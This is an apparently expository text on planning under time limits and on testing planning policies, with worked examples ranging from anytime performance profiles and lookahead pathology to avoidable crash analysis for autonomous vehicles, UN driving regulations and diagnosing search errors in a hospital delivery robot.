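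The competition also has agile tracks, which reward speed and ignore the plan's cost. In the 2023 numeric version, a planner scored 1 if it found a plan within one second and 1 − log T / log 300 if it took T seconds, up to the limit of 300. Going from 1 second to 17 therefore lowers the score by about half a point, as much as going from 17 seconds to 300.

The 2026 International Planning Competition again had optimal, satisficing and agile tracks for numeric planning, where states include quantities such as fuel. Its rules kept the problems secret until the evaluation so that nobody could tune a planner to them. The organisers presented the results at that year's main planning conference, according to Oxford Robotics Institute's *GOALS@ICAPS Recap* (2026).

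### A performance profile

A *performance profile* records how a planner's plan improves with computing time. The one below is for a robot that stands still while it plans, with a penalty of 5 for each second of waiting.

| Computing time (seconds) | Plan's cost | Cost of waiting | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 | 100.5 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 2.5 | 86.5 |
| 1 | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| 2 | 79 | 10 | 89 |

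One second is the best of these budgets, because another second of planning lowers the plan's cost by 1 but adds 5 for waiting. The optimal plan has a cost of at least 75, so the one-second plan, with a cost of 80, is at most 6.7% above the optimum.

The penalty for waiting is often a guess, but a rough guess may be enough. A one-second budget is better than a half-second budget if the penalty is below 8 per second, and better than a two-second budget if the penalty is above 1 per second, so any penalty between 1 and 8 leads to the same choice.

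The lower bound also gives a simple stopping rule. After one second, no plan could save more than 80 − 75 = 5, which equals the penalty for waiting another second. Searching for more than one further second is therefore certain to lose more than it saves.

The figures in the table could also be averages over a set of problems. Suppose half the problems are easy, and the planner finds a plan with a cost of 70 in half a second and never improves it. The other half are hard, and the plan's cost is 98 after half a second, 90 after one second and 88 after two. The average costs are then 84, 80 and 79, as in the table. A planner that could recognise easy problems would stop after half a second on those and after one second on the hard ones. Its totals would be 72.5 and 95, which average 83.75, compared with 85 for a fixed budget of one second.

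### When another calculation is worth its time

Horvitz (from 1987 onwards) and Russell and Wefald (1991) treated a calculation as an action with a cost and a benefit. The *value of computation* is how much a calculation lowers the expected cost of what the machine will do, minus the cost of the time it takes. A calculation that cannot change the plan has no benefit, even if it gives the planner new information.

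Suppose a robot's current plan costs 80, and another route costs either 70 or 100 with equal probability. That route costs 85 on average, so without more calculation the robot should keep its plan. If it first works out the route's cost, half the time it finds 70 and switches, and half the time it stays with 80. The expected cost falls to 75. The calculation is therefore worth 5, and if each second of calculation adds 5 to the cost, it is worthwhile only if it takes less than a second. If the route cost either 82 or 100, its cost would still be uncertain, but the calculation would be worthless because the robot would keep its plan either way.

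Judging calculations one at a time can make a planner stop too soon. Suppose the current plan costs 75, and another route has two legs, each independently equally likely to cost 35 or 50. If the planner checks one leg and finds 35, it expects the whole route to cost 35 + 42.5 = 77.5, still more than 75, so checking either leg alone is worth nothing. If it checks both, there is a one in four chance that the route costs 70, which saves 5, so the pair of checks is worth 1.25. Russell and Wefald knew their approximation had this defect but accepted it because comparing all possible sequences of calculations would take too much computation.

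Deciding when to stop planning also takes time. In the mixture of easy and hard problems, recognising the easy ones saved an average of 1.25, equivalent to a quarter of a second of waiting. If the check takes longer than that, the robot does better with a fixed budget and no check. Zilberstein's approach avoids most of this delay by measuring performance profiles before deployment, so the running program only has to look up the expected improvement. This works as long as the problems in the field resemble those used to build the profiles. A warehouse robot tuned on quiet nights may stop planning far too early during the Christmas rush.

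### Deliberation that makes things worse

In the cases discussed so far, more computing has improved the plan or at least made it no worse. But in 1979 and 1980, Nau and Beal separately described game trees where searching deeper makes the program's judgement less reliable, an effect known as *lookahead pathology*.

It is easy to reproduce in a simple game. Each position is either won or lost for the player to move, who always has two moves. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. About 62% of the positions at each depth are won, the only share that stays constant from one depth to the next, and neighbouring positions are otherwise unrelated. A quick evaluation misjudges any position with 10% probability.

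If the program instead looks one move ahead, it evaluates the two resulting positions. When its own position is lost, both resulting positions are won for the opponent, and misjudging either one makes the program's position look won. The chance of misjudging at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The error is lower for won positions, about 7%, but the overall error still rises from 10% to 11.7%. Looking two moves ahead raises it to 14.1%, and four moves to 19.3%.

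Chess programs generally improve with depth, so something in this model must be wrong for chess. The usual explanation is that neighbouring positions in real games resemble each other, so a lost position tends to be surrounded by other bad ones, and one misjudgement matters less. Evaluations also tend to get more accurate late in a game. But the pathology also occurs outside artificial trees. In 2010, Nau and colleagues studied two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8 Puzzle, and found situations in each where looking further ahead hurt. This was more likely where positions had many moves, evaluations were coarse, and neighbouring positions had little in common. An engineer who uses a longer run as the reference should therefore check that it does better.

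Robots can also lose time to deliberation when each new plan looks slightly better than the last. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes such patterns in robots on small simulated grids and gives them names from psychiatry. In "optimality compulsion", a robot delays setting out because it keeps replacing a workable route with one whose cost appears less than 1% lower. Howard's example has three nearly identical routes, small random changes in the cost of a few cells, and a planner that replans at every step and accepts any plan no worse than the current one. In "plan churn", the robot does move but keeps rewriting the first few steps of its route.

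The improvements are illusory because they come from noise in the estimates. Suppose all three routes cost 100, and at every step random noise raises or lowers each estimate by 0.4. The cheapest route then appears to cost 99.7 on average. A robot that switches whenever another route looks cheaper will switch at three steps in eight on average, each time for an apparent saving of 0.8 and no real one.

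Howard recommends replanning only when the expected improvement exceeds a threshold and offsets the cost of switching. With a threshold of 1, the robot in this example would never switch. The rule will sometimes reject a real improvement, but only one worth less than 1. Howard arranged the grids to bring out each pattern, so we can use them to see how it arises but not how common it is in working robots. To detect dithering, he suggests counting replans, taking the median improvement per replan, and comparing the arrival time with that of a robot that accepts an adequate route. The arrival time is essential because a badly dithering robot would score almost perfectly if judged only on the cost of its final route.

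### Eight hundred robots and one second

The League of Robot Runners, a competition that began in 2023, gives planners a hard deadline. Each team's program controls a fleet of simulated warehouse robots that receive new tasks as they finish old ones, and the score is the number of tasks completed. Koenig (2023), in *New Multi-Agent Path Finding Competition*, invited every kind of method but warned entrants that "the clock is always ticking". The program has about one second to choose every robot's next move, and if it is late, the robots stand still.

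That leaves very little time per robot. *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (2024), by the team that won in 2023, covers fleets of up to 10,000 robots, which leaves as little as a tenth of a millisecond for each. The winning program was a receding-horizon planner, and the team names the short-sightedness of such planners as an open problem.

The next season drew 1,513 submissions from 50 teams, according to Chen (2026), in *[2nd CFP] League of Robot Runners, 2026 Edition!*. A team from HSE University in Russia came first in every category, as reported in www1.ru's *Russian Scientists Win International Robotics Competition* (2025).

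Those winners can now be compared with a stronger program. In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) reran the top two entries from the combined track, No Man's Sky and Kitty Knight, on a map with 819 free cells. They compared both entries with PLATM, a program their coding agent had written. All three programs had the same hardware, the same tasks and one second per step. The table gives the mean number of completed tasks over eight runs.

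| Robots | No Man's Sky | Kitty Knight | PLATM | PLATM's lead over the better entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 645 | 687 | 737 | 7% |
| 200 | 1,208 | 1,219 | 1,357 | 11% |
| 400 | 2,384 | 1,957 | 2,648 | 11% |
| 700 | 2,611 | 1,280 | 2,790 | 7% |
| 800 | 3,151 | 2,065 | 4,253 | 35% |

With 800 robots, only 19 cells are empty. If these three programs were the only ones known, No Man's Sky would have received the maximum score of 1 on that problem under the planning competition's method before PLATM existed. It would now receive 0.74 with the same code. Random variation can't account for the difference, since the standard deviations were about 70 tasks or less. The table also shows that No Man's Sky completed far more tasks overall than Kitty Knight but fewer with 100 robots, which a total alone wouldn't show.

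A much better result was possible within one second, so the deadline alone does not explain why the earlier entries fell short. How much a program can do in that second depends on how it uses the time. An early version of PLATM completed only 54 tasks because its backtracking ran past the limit and its robots blocked one another. The coding agent later changed the program so that it turned waiting robots towards their next move in advance and scored possible moves by simulating a few steps ahead. For the less crowded problems, the agent also reduced the time spent creating threads, which helped keep the program under one second. The whole search took 42 hours and about $700 of computing.

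The comparison somewhat favours PLATM because the competition has ranked teams on hidden problems, whereas Eder and colleagues developed PLATM on this map, with its five problems as the target. They report that it also does well on problems not used in its development. Nobody has shown that 4,253 is close to the maximum. The obvious relaxation, which lets robots pass through each other, would give an upper bound far above what 800 robots could achieve with 19 empty cells.

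The 2026 edition makes the best known solutions harder to interpret. Chen announced that robots would now be delayed at random, and that the team with the most best known solutions would win a separate $1,000 prize. Unless every team faces the same delays, some of those solutions will be partly due to luck, and a planner that falls short of one may have planned just as well.

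## Deciding whether a bad outcome was avoidable

Random delays can hold up a fleet of robots no matter how well its planner chooses, and a car can crash because another driver swerved into it. Earlier methods of testing policies searched for environments in which a policy fails and reported every failure they found, avoidable or not. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) argues that a failure should count against a policy only if another policy would have done better.

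### What counts as a bug

On this principle, a *bug* is a state from which some other policy does better than the one under test. In a *qualitative bug*, the policy never reaches the goal although a plan exists. In a *quantitative bug*, it reaches the goal at a higher cost than necessary. If the van's policy parks it at A permanently, the depot is a qualitative bug. If the policy takes the 12-minute route, the depot is a quantitative bug with a gap of 2 minutes. If floods have closed every road to the customer, the depot is not a bug, whatever the policy does.

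The tester's objective can be narrower than the designers'. A car's planner trades safety against travel time and many other goals, but a tester may check only whether it avoids collisions wherever that is possible. Steinmetz and colleagues see good reason to test such essentials separately, because a learned policy is unlikely to be optimal on everything at once.

A state can be a bug even if the first action the policy takes there is optimal. Suppose the van starts from a garage one minute from the depot, with only one road out. Under the policy, the van drives to the depot and then takes the 12-minute route, so the trip takes 13 minutes when 11 was possible. The garage is therefore a bug, although the mistake comes later, at the depot.

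Steinmetz and colleagues rejected a definition that covers only states where the action itself is wrong, because it can miss a policy that fails completely. Suppose a robot has to leave a building, and the tester cares only whether it gets out. Two rooms each have an exit, and a door connects them. A policy that always goes through the connecting door never leaves, but only because it makes that choice in both rooms. Neither choice is wrong by itself, since the robot could go next door and then walk out.

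### Why a lower bound cannot confirm a bug

Deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as planning itself, and testers mostly want to test policies on problems too large to solve optimally. They therefore use *test oracles*, procedures that can confirm some bugs without computing the optimum. An oracle built from lower bounds on a plan's cost would be convenient, because researchers have many ways to compute such bounds, including admissible heuristics.

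A lower bound on the optimal cost cannot show that a policy's plan is suboptimal. Suppose the plan costs 14 and the lower bound is 9. The optimum may be 9, which would make the gap 5, or 14, which would make the plan optimal. As in the gap interval described earlier, the lower bound only limits how large the gap can be. An alternative plan that costs 12 does show that there is a gap, because the optimum is then at most 12 and the gap at least 2. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that, in general, a bound on the optimum can confirm a bug only if it amounts to a better solution than the policy's own.

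They also found that comparing two states doesn't help. Suppose the policy's plan costs 20 from one state and 40 from another. If the optimal cost rises by less than 20 from the first state to the second, the policy's gap must have grown, so the second state must be a bug. To prove this with bounds, the tester needs an upper bound on the second optimum that is less than 20 above a lower bound on the first. But that lower bound is at most 20, because the policy itself achieves 20 from the first state. The upper bound must then be below 40, which by itself shows that the second plan is not optimal, so the tester doesn't need the first state.

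We can know that a better solution exists without having a written plan for it. In the blocks world, a robot can undo every action, so if it started from a solvable state, it can always return there and solve the problem. Any failure to reach the goal is then a bug, and the oracle only has to detect the failure.

### Three kinds of test oracle

A *plan-improvement* oracle starts from the plan the policy followed and looks for a better one. One such oracle uses Aras, a program that searches the neighbourhood of a plan for shortcuts. Another tries every sequence of up to two actions and then follows the policy. From the depot, it would try driving to B, where the policy continues to the customer, and find the 10-minute route.

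*Metamorphic* oracles compare a policy's results on two related problems. If the policy takes 15 minutes from one state and 18 from another that is known to be easier, the easier state must be a bug, because an optimal plan from there would take at most 15 minutes, at least 3 fewer than the policy took. This holds even if the 15-minute plan is not optimal, and it doesn't require finding a better plan for the easier state.

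The difficulty is knowing which state is easier. Eniser and colleagues (2022) worked this out by hand for three simple video games, by making obstacles easier to avoid. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023), automated it for classical planning. Before testing begins, their program derives a rule that gives a number D for a pair of states s and t, such that reaching the goal costs at least D less from t than from s. It follows that

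optimum from t ≤ policy's cost from s − D

If D is 4 in the example above, the optimum for t, the easier state, is at most 11 minutes, and the gap is at least 7. D can also be negative. If it is −2, t may be up to 2 minutes harder than s, but its optimum is at most 17 minutes, so the 18-minute plan is still too long.

Eisenhut and colleagues got better results with an oracle that stores the best upper bound found so far for every state that came up in testing. When the oracle improves one bound, it uses D to update the bounds of related states. If it finds a bug partway through a policy run, it also marks the earlier states in the run as bugs, since the policy leads from all of them to the same mistake. The oracle typically found bugs much faster than searching for better plans did. Combined with plan improvement, it flagged between 5.0% and 84.1% of the tested states, depending on the domain.

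The third kind of oracle compares the policy with other policies. Training a neural network produces many intermediate versions, which developers usually discard. If any of them does better from a given state than the final policy, the final policy has a bug in that state. The comparison requires no further training, only time to run the other versions.

### How many states the oracles flag

Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann tried this third approach in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (ICAPS 2026). They tested ASNets, neural networks that learn one policy for all problems in a domain, on ten domains from the 2023 planning competition's learning track. They took one of 240 intermediate versions as the policy under test and 20 others to compare with it. Each oracle had two hours per problem to examine up to 100 states, which an earlier study had generated by random walks.

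The basic oracle runs up to five other versions from each state, giving priority to those that have exposed the most bugs per run so far. It stops a run once its plan cost reaches that of the tested policy's plan. An extended oracle also starts the other versions partway along the tested policy's path, since a version that is worse over the whole path may still do better on part of it. The combined oracle adds metamorphic comparison and plan improvement, and the methods share their upper bounds. The table shows its results.

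| Domain | Unsolved states | Flagged as bugs | Solved states | Flagged as bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 675 | 75.0% | 3,983 | 77.4% |
| Childsnack | 2,493 | 3.2% | 731 | 42.8% |
| Ferry | 0 | – | 4,674 | 17.6% |
| Floortile | 2,569 | 9.6% | 494 | 32.4% |
| Miconic | 0 | – | 5,809 | 63.2% |
| Rovers | 1,956 | 99.2% | 1,169 | 37.7% |
| Satellite | 65 | 100.0% | 3,700 | 50.9% |
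| Sokoban | 3,076 | 73.2% | 600 | 28.5% |
| Spanner | 611 | 4.9% | 4,895 | 79.8% |
| Transport | 282 | 99.3% | 3,393 | 56.3% |

Comparing versions worked very well in some domains and badly in others. In Blocksworld, the basic oracle flagged 65.3% of the solved states, compared with 33.4% for the strongest earlier oracle. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it flagged 4.8%, compared with 28.5%. The Sokoban versions probably shared the same weaknesses, since ten of them together solved only 8 of 43 problems and a single version solved 7.

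A low share of flagged states can mean either that the failures were unavoidable or that the oracle missed the bugs. Steinmetz and colleagues could tell which because, for domains with dead ends, they wrote special programs that decided exactly which states were solvable. In Floortile, where robots paint a floor and can block their own way, only 4.6% of the unsolved states had any plan, so nearly all the failures were unavoidable. In VisitAll, where a robot has to visit every square of a grid, every state was solvable, so every failure was a bug. The two-action lookahead flagged only 19.8% of these bugs.

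The same check is possible for part of the 2026 table. Every state in Blocksworld is solvable, so all 675 unsolved states were bugs, and the strongest oracle in the study missed a quarter of them. Checking the solved states this way would require optimal planning, which Steinmetz and colleagues found completely infeasible on most of their benchmarks. In Ferry, 82.4% of the solved states went unflagged. The plans for those states may all be optimal, or the oracle may have missed some that weren't.

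The flagged share also depends on how the tester chooses states. In one Blocksworld experiment, Steinmetz and colleagues steered the random walks towards states from which the policy took a long time to reach the goal. The share of generated states that were qualitative bugs rose from 8.5% to 64.4%, although the policy hadn't changed. Steering the walks this way finds bugs efficiently, but it makes the share useless for estimating how often the policy would fail in deployment. The share also doesn't reflect how serious the bugs are, because a plan one step too long counts as much as one a hundred steps too long.

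### Rewinding a collision

For a car, the tester usually wants to know whether the planner could have avoided a particular crash. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) answered this by rewinding a simulation to two seconds before the collision, an interval based on research into human reaction times. They then reran it with a different driver in the same car. The other vehicles could react to the new driver, which they couldn't have done in a replay of recorded traffic.

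The simple planner under test slowed down for the nearest vehicle within a fan-shaped area in front of it. After each collision, an optimisation program tried 100 other settings for the planner, varying how hard it braked and how wide an area it watched. If none avoided the crash, a safety-seeking driver took over. At each step, this driver considered 30 random actions and chose the one with the lowest estimated risk of a collision.

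The tests simulated an intersection without traffic lights. In one scene the car went straight on while an oncoming vehicle turned across its path, and in the other a vehicle came from the side. For each scene, Nishiyama and colleagues trained 100 policies to drive the other vehicles, 50 to behave as differently from one another as possible and 50 to behave alike. Each row of the table covers 15,000 simulations.

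| Scene | Other drivers | Collisions | Avoided with other settings | Avoided only by the safety-seeking driver | Not avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oncoming turn | Alike | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming turn | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Crossing | Alike | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Crossing | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

With varied drivers, at least one alternative avoided the collision in 293 of the 388 cases, about 76%. In one of these cases, the car in front stopped suddenly on a corner. The planner braked, then accelerated again and hit it, because the area it was monitoring had become too narrow to include the stopped car. A wider area would have prevented that crash, though Nishiyama and colleagues warn that it could make the planner drive worse elsewhere.

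The last column's label, "unavoidable", is stronger than the method supports. The column counts collisions that happened under all 100 settings and also with one rather crude driver. Some of them probably were unavoidable. In a group of collisions near the start of the course, the other vehicle had left its route and driven straight at the car. A better driver might have avoided some of the rest.

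The length of the rewind matters as well. The simulated car had a top speed of 2 metres per second and could brake at 1 metre per second squared, so two seconds was just enough for it to stop. If a faster car approached a blind junction at a reckless speed, a two-second rewind might begin when the crash was already certain. The crash would then be classed as unavoidable, even though the planner caused it by a mistake five seconds before. A longer rewind would include that mistake, but it would also give the new driver time to end up in a completely different situation, which is why Nishiyama and colleagues kept the rewind short.

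### Hazards hidden from view

Whether a crash was avoidable sometimes depends on when the planner could first detect the danger. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and can stop in about 7 metres once it brakes. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead, the car can stop in time. If the pedestrian appears 5 metres ahead, it can't, but it could have if it had already slowed down because of the van.

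*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds tests around this distinction. Each test takes recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and adds a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle that stays hidden until a chosen moment. The *reaction window* is the time between this hazard's appearance and its collision with a reference car. For each test, a program searches up to 1,316 manoeuvres for one that would have kept the reference car safe. If the program finds a safe manoeuvre that begins when the hazard appears, the test is *Reactive*. If it finds one only by starting earlier, at the moment the car would have seen the hazard with an unobstructed view, the test is *Anticipatory*. If it finds none from either starting point, the test remains unresolved.

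A cruder way to find crashes caused by poor visibility is to keep those that don't happen when the planner can see through obstacles. Ma and colleagues applied this filter to 515 tests with PDM-Closed, a planner that compares several candidate paths, and it kept 56. But in 35 of those 56, a safe manoeuvre still existed after the hazard appeared, so a better response could have avoided the crash even without an earlier view.

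Collision outcomes alone can be misleading, even when a planner avoids a collision. When planners had three seconds to react to a cyclist instead of one, PDM-Closed's collision rate fell from 59.1% to 5.5%, but LatentDriver, a learned planner, collided more often. In 29 situations, LatentDriver avoided the cyclist with one second's warning but hit the cyclist with three. Ma and colleagues think it was getting past before the cyclist arrived in the one-second tests. With three seconds to react, it typically didn't brake.

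Crashes in the Anticipatory tests could still be avoided, even though no manoeuvre in the search was safe once the hazard had appeared. With pedestrians, a basic car-following planner crashed in every test, and a more cautious version crashed in 11.6% of them. When there was no hazard, the cautious version covered a median of 23.9 metres in four seconds, compared with 40.9 for the basic one. It was often somewhere else when the pedestrian stepped out, and Ma and colleagues count only 6.1% of its tests as successful responses. How much to blame a planner for such a crash depends on how slowly you think it should have been driving. When Ma and colleagues made the reference car 20% slower, about half of the Anticipatory tests with pedestrians and cyclists became Reactive.

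### What the reference should be allowed to know

OnCue searches for safe manoeuvres using the recorded future of every road user, which no planner has, so it can choose a swerve that is safe only because the next car happens to turn off. The optimiser in the rewinding experiment has a similar advantage, since it looks for settings after each crash and no single setting has to work for all the crashes.

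The van with the level crossing on its route shows the problem with this. A driver who knew the state of the barrier in advance would take the 10-minute route through B on three days out of four and the 12-minute route through A on the others, for an average of 10.5 minutes. A van that always goes through A is 1.5 minutes a day slower on average than that driver. But no policy without that knowledge can average less than 12 minutes, so the depot is not a bug. When outcomes are uncertain, the alternative policy has to work with the same information as the policy under test.

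A hindsight reference is still useful. It takes little compute, and if a thorough search shows that even a driver who knows the future couldn't avoid a crash from a given point, the planner isn't to blame for what it did after that point. If the reference does avoid the crash, the tester has reason to investigate further but hasn't yet proved anything about the planner.

One way to follow it up is to train a planner on the safe manoeuvres and see whether it can use them without knowing the future. Ma and colleagues did this with LatentDriver. After further training on recorded driving alone, it hit the hazard in 78.4% of 484 Reactive tests. When the safe manoeuvres made up half of the training material, it hit the hazard in 23.7%. It had only its own observations to use, so many of the collisions were avoidable in the stricter sense. The new version also drove more slowly, covering 58.4 metres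 in eight seconds when there was no hazard, compared with 71.1 for the earlier version, and it touched other road users in 4.6% of all tests, compared with 0.4%. It is the better policy if the only objective is to avoid the hidden hazard, but if progress and other collisions count too, which version is better depends on how they are weighted.

### Reference drivers

A careful human driver is another possible standard. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The modelled driver is never drunk, tired or distracted, which makes it better than the average driver. It can't foresee the future, so it starts to respond only after what it sees contradicts what it expected, for example when an oncoming car starts to drift out of its lane. It responds later if the evidence builds up slowly. In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues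 at Waymo simulated this driver in reconstructions of fatal crashes. It avoided 62.5% of the collisions, while Waymo's system avoided 75%.

UN Regulation 157, which dates from 2020 and covers automated lane keeping on motorways, compares the automated system with a "competent and careful human driver". Its guidance models this driver in three situations: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead moves out of the lane and reveals another, or a vehicle ahead brakes. After recognising the danger, the modelled driver takes 0.75 seconds to start braking and can then brake at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. The automated system has to avoid any collision that this driver would have avoided.

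Such a model has the advantages that it requires only what people can do, anyone can run it on a recorded crash, and the public already accepts the risk from careful drivers. But a machine can meet this standard and still cause crashes that it could have prevented. In the earlier example, a pedestrian appears 12 metres in front of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. With the regulation's figures, and ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force, the human driver covers 7.5 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 5.6 metres per second. A machine that starts braking after 0.1 seconds stops with more than 4 metres to spare. If its planner delayed braking until the car hit the pedestrian as hard as the human driver would have, the machine would still meet the human standard.

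In Steinmetz and colleagues' terms, a reference driver is another policy to compare the planner with. If it avoids a crash that the planner had, using only what the planner could see, the planner has a bug. If it crashes too, we still can't tell whether the planner has a bug, because a better policy may exist. A regulator may still treat such a crash as acceptable when deciding how much to demand of manufacturers, but that doesn't make the crash unavoidable.

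A human standard can also be stricter than a search for last-moment manoeuvres. Careful drivers slow down beside a row of parked vans because a child might run out. A planner that passes the vans at full speed has already fallen short of that standard, even if it could not have avoided the child once it appeared. The regulation's three situations don't capture this foresight, because the modelled driver only reacts.

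The newest UN rules still use a careful human driver as the benchmark, but they don't set a fixed formula for the comparison. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a framework for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The framework consists of Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises the standard as being at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules are not yet binding everywhere. The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation 185 to the participating countries on 30 July, giving them six months to object, and Canada, for example, must pass its own regulation before it can enforce the framework.

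According to the session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafts put more weight on a *safety case*, a manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe, and on monitoring vehicles in service, instead of relying mainly on strict pass-or-fail tests. Proposed guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the careful driver as a general concept for comparison. Manufacturers are to explain how they apply it. They may use a model of a reference driver, a description of how such a driver behaves, or both, and the guidance does not presume that any approach is better than the others.

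This makes sense for city traffic, where three motorway situations would cover very little. But two manufacturers can measure themselves against different drivers, so both can claim to meet the standard without their results being comparable. The standard also applies to the system's overall level of safety, and a planner that is safer than a careful human across a million journeys could still cause a crash that almost any human would have avoided.

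The wording of the draft regulation may partly answer the objection that a human standard is too low for machines. The draft, which a UN working party approved in January 2026, requires a system to perform at least as well as the careful driver and also to be "free from unreasonable safety risk", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). A regulator could argue that hitting a pedestrian when the car had 4 metres to spare is an unreasonable risk, even if a human would have done the same. It is not yet clear whether regulators will read the rule that way.

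## Finding the cause of a bad decision

A planner that could have avoided a crash may have needed more time, a better map or a different objective. To find out what to repair, an engineer has to work out which decision went wrong, rerun it, and compare the planner's scores for what it did and what it should have done. If the search is at fault, the engineer finally changes its settings one at a time.

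### Which decision went wrong

Sometimes an agent fails because its task has no solution, not because it made a bad decision. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives each task to both the agent and a separate search program, which tries out actions in a simulator. The test records an agent error if the search program finds a plan and the agent fails, and an environment error if no plan exists. In a grid world with pools of lava, about 6,815 of 10,000 generated tasks had no solution. An agent with a correct model failed on exactly those tasks, while agents with planted defects, such as a model that left out the lava, also failed on about 2,138 solvable ones.

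A defect doesn't always cause more failures. In an aircraft task, the agent with the standard model failed on about 263 solvable problems, while the defective versions failed on only 96 to 125 because they flew faster, which happened to prevent collisions. The method also needs predictable outcomes and a fast search. In the game Flappy Bird, the search timed out on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks. Mehta and colleagues infer from an agent's error that its model is inaccurate. This doesn't always hold for planners, because a planner with a perfect model can still fail through poor search.

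If the failure was avoidable, the next step is to find the decision that caused it. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) defines a *fault* as an action taken in a state where some policy could still guarantee safety, but which can lead to a state where none can. Suppose a truck can change its speed by one unit per step and then moves that many metres. It is 12 metres from the end of its track, at speed 3. It accelerates to 4, which leaves 8 metres, then to 5, which leaves 3. Then it brakes to 4 and runs off the end. After the first acceleration, the truck needed 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres to stop and had 8. After the second, it needed 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres and had only 3. The second acceleration is therefore the fault.

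Jain and colleagues search for faults backwards from the end of a run, saving each result to reuse for earlier states. Their best method found a fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and almost always exactly one. When outcomes are random, a run can contain several faults, because the agent may return to safety by luck after the first. To explain a suboptimal run rather than an unsafe one, the engineer can look for the decision that added most to the suboptimality gap.

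### Replaying the decision

Suppose a robot is carrying medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. At a junction it turns left into a service corridor and reaches the ward in 70 seconds. A second robot with the same map and sensors gets to the junction moments later, turns right through the main hall, and reaches the ward in 52 seconds. The left turn therefore wasted at least 18 seconds.

The robot's planner starts from its previous plan, tries 400 random changes in 0.2 seconds, and keeps the plan with the lowest score. A plan's score is its predicted travel time in seconds, plus 2 for each person the robot is predicted to pass closely. The planner works out the first 30 seconds in detail and adds an estimate of the time from there to the ward.

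To replay the decision, the engineer needs everything that could have affected it: the robot's position, its map, the people it had detected, its previous plan, the random seed and the software version. The log should also include the number of changes the planner tried, because a workstation ten times as fast as the robot would try 4,000 in 0.2 seconds and might choose differently. With the logged seed and exactly 400 changes, the planner turns left again. If it had turned right, the engineer would have had to look for something missing from the log or for another source of randomness, such as the timing of parallel threads.

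One run of the scheduler on the Perseverance Mars rover goes through many intermediate schedules, and sending them all to Earth would take too much bandwidth. As Reich and Chien describe, the rover instead sends a summary with the initial conditions, the final conditions and the status of every activity. A tool on Earth called test\_gen then reruns the scheduling code from the initial conditions and records every step. It also reconstructs the scheduler's forecasts of energy, peak power and other resources, which can help engineers find the limit that kept an activity out of the schedule.

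### Comparing the planner's own scores

The engineer now applies the robot's own cost function to both plans. The planner predicts 69 seconds and no people for the left turn, which gives a cost of 69. It predicts 53 seconds and three people for the right turn, which gives a cost of 59. The right turn has the lower cost, so the planner made a *search error*, which means it missed a plan that was better by its own objective.

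If the right turn had not scored better, the cause would have been a *model or objective error*. With a penalty of 10 per person, for example, the right turn would score 83, and the planner would choose the left turn however long it searched. Its predicted times are close to the real ones, so the preference must come from the objective. The hospital would have to decide whether keeping clear of three people is worth 18 seconds. If it is, the robot was right to turn left, and the engineer should not have judged it by arrival time alone. Now suppose the penalty is 2, but the map shows a locked door in the hall and the planner predicts 95 seconds for the right turn. The model must then be wrong, because the second robot took only 52 seconds.

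A short horizon complicates the comparison, because the planner never works out the whole trip. For the left turn, it adds an estimated 39 seconds to the first 30, which gives the same total of 69. If it had estimated only 20 seconds, the left turn would have scored 50 and beaten the right turn's 59, although the right turn is better over the whole trip. The engineer should therefore compare the plans twice, once by the scores the planner used and once by the costs of the complete plans. If the two comparisons rank the plans differently, the horizon or the estimate is at fault.

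The comparison can prove a search error but can't rule one out. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) explains the distinction commonly made in that field. In a *search error*, the program fails to find the highest-scoring translation, and in a *model error*, the model gives a worse translation a higher score. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) counted a search error whenever the correct transcript had a higher probability than the program's output. It found these in at most 1% of sentences, and model errors were far more common. But the count misses search errors where a third transcript had a higher probability than both. Similarly, a robot with a faulty map may also search poorly.

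### Changing one thing at a time

Once the comparison has shown a search error, the engineer reruns the decision with different settings.

| Change | If the decision improves | If it does not | Hospital robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times the computation | The planner stopped too early | Local optimum, or a need for far more time | 4,000 changes: left |
| Other random seeds | Bad luck in the original run | Systematic cause, or success is very rare | 20 seeds: left every time |
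| Another starting plan | Local optimum near the old start | Same local optimum again, or the start doesn't matter | Start from a coarse route search: right |
| Longer horizon | Trap or bad estimate at the old horizon | Deeper trap, or the horizon doesn't matter | 60 seconds: left |

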